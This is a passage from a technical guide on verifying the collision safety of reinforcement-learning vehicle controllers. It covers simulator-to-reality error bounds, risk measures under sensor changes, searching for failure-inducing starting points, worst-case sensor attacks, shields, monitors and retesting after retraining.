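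Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out how such errors build up. Their main theorem is about expected reward, but a step of its proof also covers collisions. At the start, the simulator and reality agree completely, so their distributions overlap by 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of the overlap, so after H steps at least (1 − η)^H is left. If we treat a crashed vehicle as staying crashed, the probability of a collision within H steps is the probability of being in a crashed state at step H. The simulated and real values can therefore differ by at most

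1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη

For η = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is 9.5 percentage points, or 10 with the simpler formula on the right, while the whole requirement is 1%.

An error that large is possible. For example, if a vehicle never crashes in the simulator but crashes with probability 0.001 at every step in reality, it will crash within 100 steps in 9.5% of real runs. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of two-state models to prove that no tighter bound on the reward is possible in general.

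Most errors do less damage. On the small grid from the first example, the west policy collides only if the steering fails at two turns in a row. Raising the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.101 raises the collision probability from 1% to only 1.02%, because the steering hardly matters anywhere else. But a mistake about how failures are related can be serious. For example, if the steering fails with probability 0.5 right after another failure, the policy collides in 5% of runs, even if the steering still fails on only 10% of commands overall.

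The practical remedy is to collect field data. With 10,000 logged commands, the engineer can estimate the steering failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and repeat the simulations with several rates between 9.4% and 10.6%. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 points takes about 346,000 commands. The engineer can also check the logs for whether failures come in clusters.

A series of 299 real test runs without a collision supports the 1% limit without relying on the simulator, though only for floors, loads and starting points like those in the test.

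### From a simulated system to a changed one

For vehicles that move continuously, the engineer can also record how close each run came to a collision. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this margin to bound the risk of a system that differs from the simulated one.

They score each run by its smallest margin, with the sign reversed. If a car's smallest margin beyond the required distance from the wall was 0.2 m, the run scores −0.2. A positive score means that the car came too close. They summarize the scores of many runs with the 90% value-at-risk, which is the level that 90% of the scores stay at or below, and the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst 10%. A negative 90% value-at-risk means that at least 90% of the runs were safe.

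The first theorem compares pairs of runs, one from each system, with the same random events. If the two paths are never more than Δ apart, then

risk of the changed system ≤ risk of the simulated system + Δ

The reason is that moving the car by at most Δ brings it at most Δ closer to the wall. The theorem holds for any risk measure that never falls when every run gets worse and that rises by exactly c when every score rises by c.

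A second theorem replaces Δ with the risk of the gap, which is smaller because most pairs of paths stay closer together than the worst pair. The theorem requires the risk of a sum to be no more than the sum of the risks. Conditional value-at-risk always satisfies this, but ordinary value-at-risk doesn't always, so the theorem doesn't fully justify the value-at-risk bounds that the paper derives from it.

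Finding Δ is the hard part. One way to do it is to calculate how much the gap can grow in each step, which depends partly on how steeply the network's command changes with its inputs. Suppose that in each step the gap can grow by 10% and noise can add another centimeter. After 10 steps the bound is 16 cm, but after 100 it is almost 1.4 km. If the controlled system is incrementally input-to-state stable, meaning its paths stay close whenever the disturbances are similar, the bound does not grow with time. Otherwise, the engineer can run both systems side by side and measure the gap, but that requires access to the changed system.

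Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on six controllers for the same small racing car that Ivanov and colleagues studied. They simulated 50,000 runs of each controller with an ideal distance sensor that had only slight noise, another 50,000 with five random rays missing, and another 50,000 with a sensor model learned from real readings. The table shows the 90% value-at-risk in meters. The last column is the bound for the learned sensor, calculated from the results with missing rays:

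| Algorithm and units per layer | Ideal sensor | Missing rays | Learned sensor | Bound for learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 2.02 |
| DDPG, 64 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 1.59 |
| DDPG, 128 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 1.57 |
| TD3, 64 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 1.83 |
| TD3, 64 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.81 |
| TD3, 128 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.94 |

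All six controllers passed with the ideal sensor, and none passed with either of the other two sensors. An engineer who chose the controller with the lowest risk in the ideal simulation would have picked the one with the highest risk with the learned sensor. The controller that did best with the learned sensor had ranked second to last in the ideal simulation.

The bounds were correct in every case, but they were 12 to 21 times larger than the measured risks. The paper describes them as "a bit larger". They were too large to show that any controller was safe. They did identify the best two controllers, but computing the bounds required runs with the learned sensor, and the risk can be measured directly from those runs.

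Network size made no clear difference to risk. For both training algorithms, the 128-unit network with the learned sensor had a risk between those of the two 64-unit networks.

The simplified model was a better guide to ranking in the second case study, in which four controllers steered an underwater vehicle along a pipeline, first in that model and then in a detailed physics simulator. The controller with by far the highest risk in the simplified model (−1.9) also had the highest in the detailed one (5.1), and the risks of the other three were negative in both. But the bounds for all four were positive, so again they did not guarantee that any controller was safe. Both case studies compare one simulator with another, so the gap between a simulator and a real vehicle could be larger.

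An engineer who adopts this method for the 1% limit should use the 99% value-at-risk, because a controller that fails in 9% of runs can still have a negative 90% value-at-risk.

### The worst starting point

An average collision probability of 0.66% over 200 starting cells is compatible with one cell from which the vehicle always crashes. About 50 of the 10,000 runs start in each cell, so a single fatal cell would produce about 50 collisions, which is the number the engineer saw. The engineer should therefore first check where the 50 runs that crashed started.

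To show that the collision probability is at most 1% from every cell, the engineer needs at least 299 collision-free runs from each, or 59,800 in total. The engineer doesn't need to divide the 5% risk among the cells, because the policy passes only if every cell does, and a cell with a collision probability above 1% would pass less than 5% of the time. This many runs is feasible here, though exact calculation would give the same information faster. Neither method works for a robot with infinitely many possible starting positions, so the engineer has to search for positions where the collision probability is too high.

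Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The final controller failed too rarely to learn from, so they used failures from earlier in its training. Their program draws many random starting conditions, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails. These are the median numbers of runs needed to find a failure, over five controllers for each task:

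| Task | Random starts | Predicted bad starts |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a simulated human body standing | 110,000 | 33 |

Training the standing controller took just under 300,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more runs than that to have a 95% chance of finding one failure.

The same method helps to choose a controller. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints of the standing controller. With random starts, 36 of them never failed during the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. When the program used starts that it predicted would lead to failure, and corrected for having chosen them, it selected a controller that was more than three times as reliable.

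Mazouni and colleagues describe another option, genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter test cases and keep the most promising ones. All such searches can miss failures. The predictor learns from weaker versions of the controller, so it may miss a fault that appeared only late in training. If the search finds no failures, the engineer has some reassurance but no proof that there are none.

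### Deliberately false sensor readings

Random tests give little information about what an attacker could do. On the small grid, the east policy has to turn north in the fifth column. If an attacker changes the column reading from 5 to 4 at that moment, the policy commands "east" and drives into the wall. This one false reading raises the collision probability from 10% to 100%.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) calculates the exact worst case for finite models. The attacker may change one chosen input by at most ε in every state. As with the taxi's imprecise fuel gauge, the program keeps every action the network would take at any permitted reading, and a model checker finds the highest possible failure probability. The paper calls a policy (ε, α)-robust if no such attack changes the probability by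 more than α. In its five-state example, changing a single reading by one raises the probability of reaching a forbidden state from 0 to 1.

An engineer can use the worst-case calculation to compare finalists and, if none is robust, can protect the sensor instead. The result covers only changes of up to ε in the chosen input. It is too pessimistic for ordinary sensor noise, because noise is not chosen to cause the most harm. Adding realistic errors to the simulated readings gives a better estimate of the effect of noise.

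### People, time limits and other harms

The invented map has walls but no people. If people walk through the area, the engineer has to decide how they behave in the simulator, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic that behavior is.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids guessing by modelling the other party as an opponent in a game. The program calculates how likely the agent is to be caught if the opponent always makes the move that is worst for the agent. This works well in an open space, but in a lane one cell wide a worst-case pedestrian can always block the vehicle, so no controller could pass. The engineer would have to rule out some of the pedestrian's moves, but real people might make those moves anyway.

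The time limit is easier to deal with. Suppose that of the 10,000 runs, 50 collide, 9,940 reach the goal and 10 are still going after 100 steps. Even if those 10 all collided later, there would be 60 collisions and the upper end of the interval would be 0.77%, still below the limit on collisions. If hundreds of runs were unfinished, the engineer would need to simulate them for longer.

Finally, the requirement covers only collisions. A light scrape counts the same as a crash at full speed, and near misses and blocked lanes do not count at all. The engineer can measure several properties in the same runs by dividing the 5% risk of error among them, though this still leaves out any harm that nobody thought of. Choosing the best of 60 policies on one property can favor a policy that does badly on everything else, so the other properties are worth measuring before making the choice.

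### Shields and monitors

A shield is a program that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces actions that are too dangerous. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a shield makes decisions safe only "within the assumed model". A classical shield ensures the system never reaches a bad state. In the invented project, the steering can fail at any step, so such a shield would hardly let the vehicle move.

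A shield can instead allow a small risk at each step, but these risks add up. If it permits any action with an immediate collision risk of up to 0.5%, the total risk over 100 steps could reach 39%. The shield therefore has to limit the risk of the whole run. The same paper develops shields with such guarantees and reports that no safe shield is maximally permissive. For example, if a route has two risky shortcuts and the limit allows only one, a shield could permit either, but neither shield would permit everything the other does.

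Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from simple linear controllers. Their program switches between these controllers at fixed intervals. To verify the combination before use, it calculates which states they can reach. While running, the system uses the neural network's action if it leads to a state inside the verified region or back to one of the verified starting states. Otherwise, it uses the linear controller's action for that step.

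The program chose one linear controller for the first 100 steps and another for the next 100 to keep a pendulum upright. The method also worked on systems with more than 800 dimensions, because the verification does not involve the neural network. The engineer could use the same shield with any of the 12 architectures. However, the method requires known equations of motion, noise within fixed limits and a fixed number of steps. The shielded controller is also a new policy, so the engineer would need to measure its speed and success rate again.

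Shields can also use field data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled transitions to calculate a range for each transition probability, so that the true model lies within the ranges with a chosen confidence. The shield is safe for every model within these ranges and becomes less restrictive as data accumulates. According to the paper, earlier shields based on learned models generally lack such guarantees when data is limited. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield during training and measures the total variation distance between the estimated and true models. The estimates improved with exploration, most slowly in an aircraft task. An engineer can make this comparison only in a simulator, where the true model is available.

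A monitor is simpler, because it only checks for signs that the assumptions no longer hold. For instance, it could count steering failures in every 1,000 commands and raise an alarm at 130. If the true failure rate is 10%, a false alarm occurs about once in a thousand checks. If the rate has risen to 15%, a check raises the alarm about 96% of the time. But the vehicle may crash before the alarm, and the monitor would miss any problem it does not measure, such as a new obstacle.

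### Retraining and other architectures

A shield that does not depend on the network remains valid after retraining, but the estimate of 0.66% does not, because it applies only to one set of weights. Even a short round of extra training on one part of the map may change how the vehicle drives elsewhere, as may changes to the input processing or to the precision of the network's arithmetic.

The engineer should therefore test every update with new runs. If the team plans 12 updates and wants at most a 5% total risk of a false pass, each update needs at least 546 collision-free runs instead of 299. These tests still use the old simulator, so they won't detect changes in the vehicle or its surroundings.

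No architecture guarantees a safe controller. In any of the 12 networks, setting every weight to zero and giving "east" the highest constant produces a controller that always drives east and eventually hits a wall. The engineer can estimate how often a particular training method produces a safe controller with a given architecture, but five seeds are too few for a precise estimate.

The comparison also can't show that an architecture is the best, since a design outside the twelve compared or a different learning rate might have done better. If the model has been solved exactly and a policy reaches the best possible probability, no other architecture could exceed it, although a smaller network might equal it.

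### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Evidence needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| This policy collides in at most 1% of simulated runs | Fresh, independent runs and a sound interval | Statistical model checking |
| It collides in at most 1% of runs from every starting cell | A separate result for each cell | Probabilistic model checking, or many more simulated runs |
| It meets the limit despite small errors in the model | Logged data that limits the size of the errors | Simulation across the whole range of possible values |
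| The real vehicle meets the limit | Real runs in the conditions of use | Field tests with a sound interval |
| Sensor errors up to a given size never cause a forbidden command | A proof for every possible reading | Neural network verification |
| An attacker can raise the collision probability by at most α | Every action that false readings can cause | Worst-case model checking |
| The retrained controller meets the limit | Fresh runs with the new weights | Statistical model checking again |
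| At least 90% of training runs with this architecture give a passing policy | 29 passes from 29 seeds, at 95% confidence | Repeated training and a test of each policy |
| No network could be safer in this model | The best probability any policy can achieve | Probabilistic model checking of the full MDP |
| This architecture is always safe | None, because some weights cause crashes | None |
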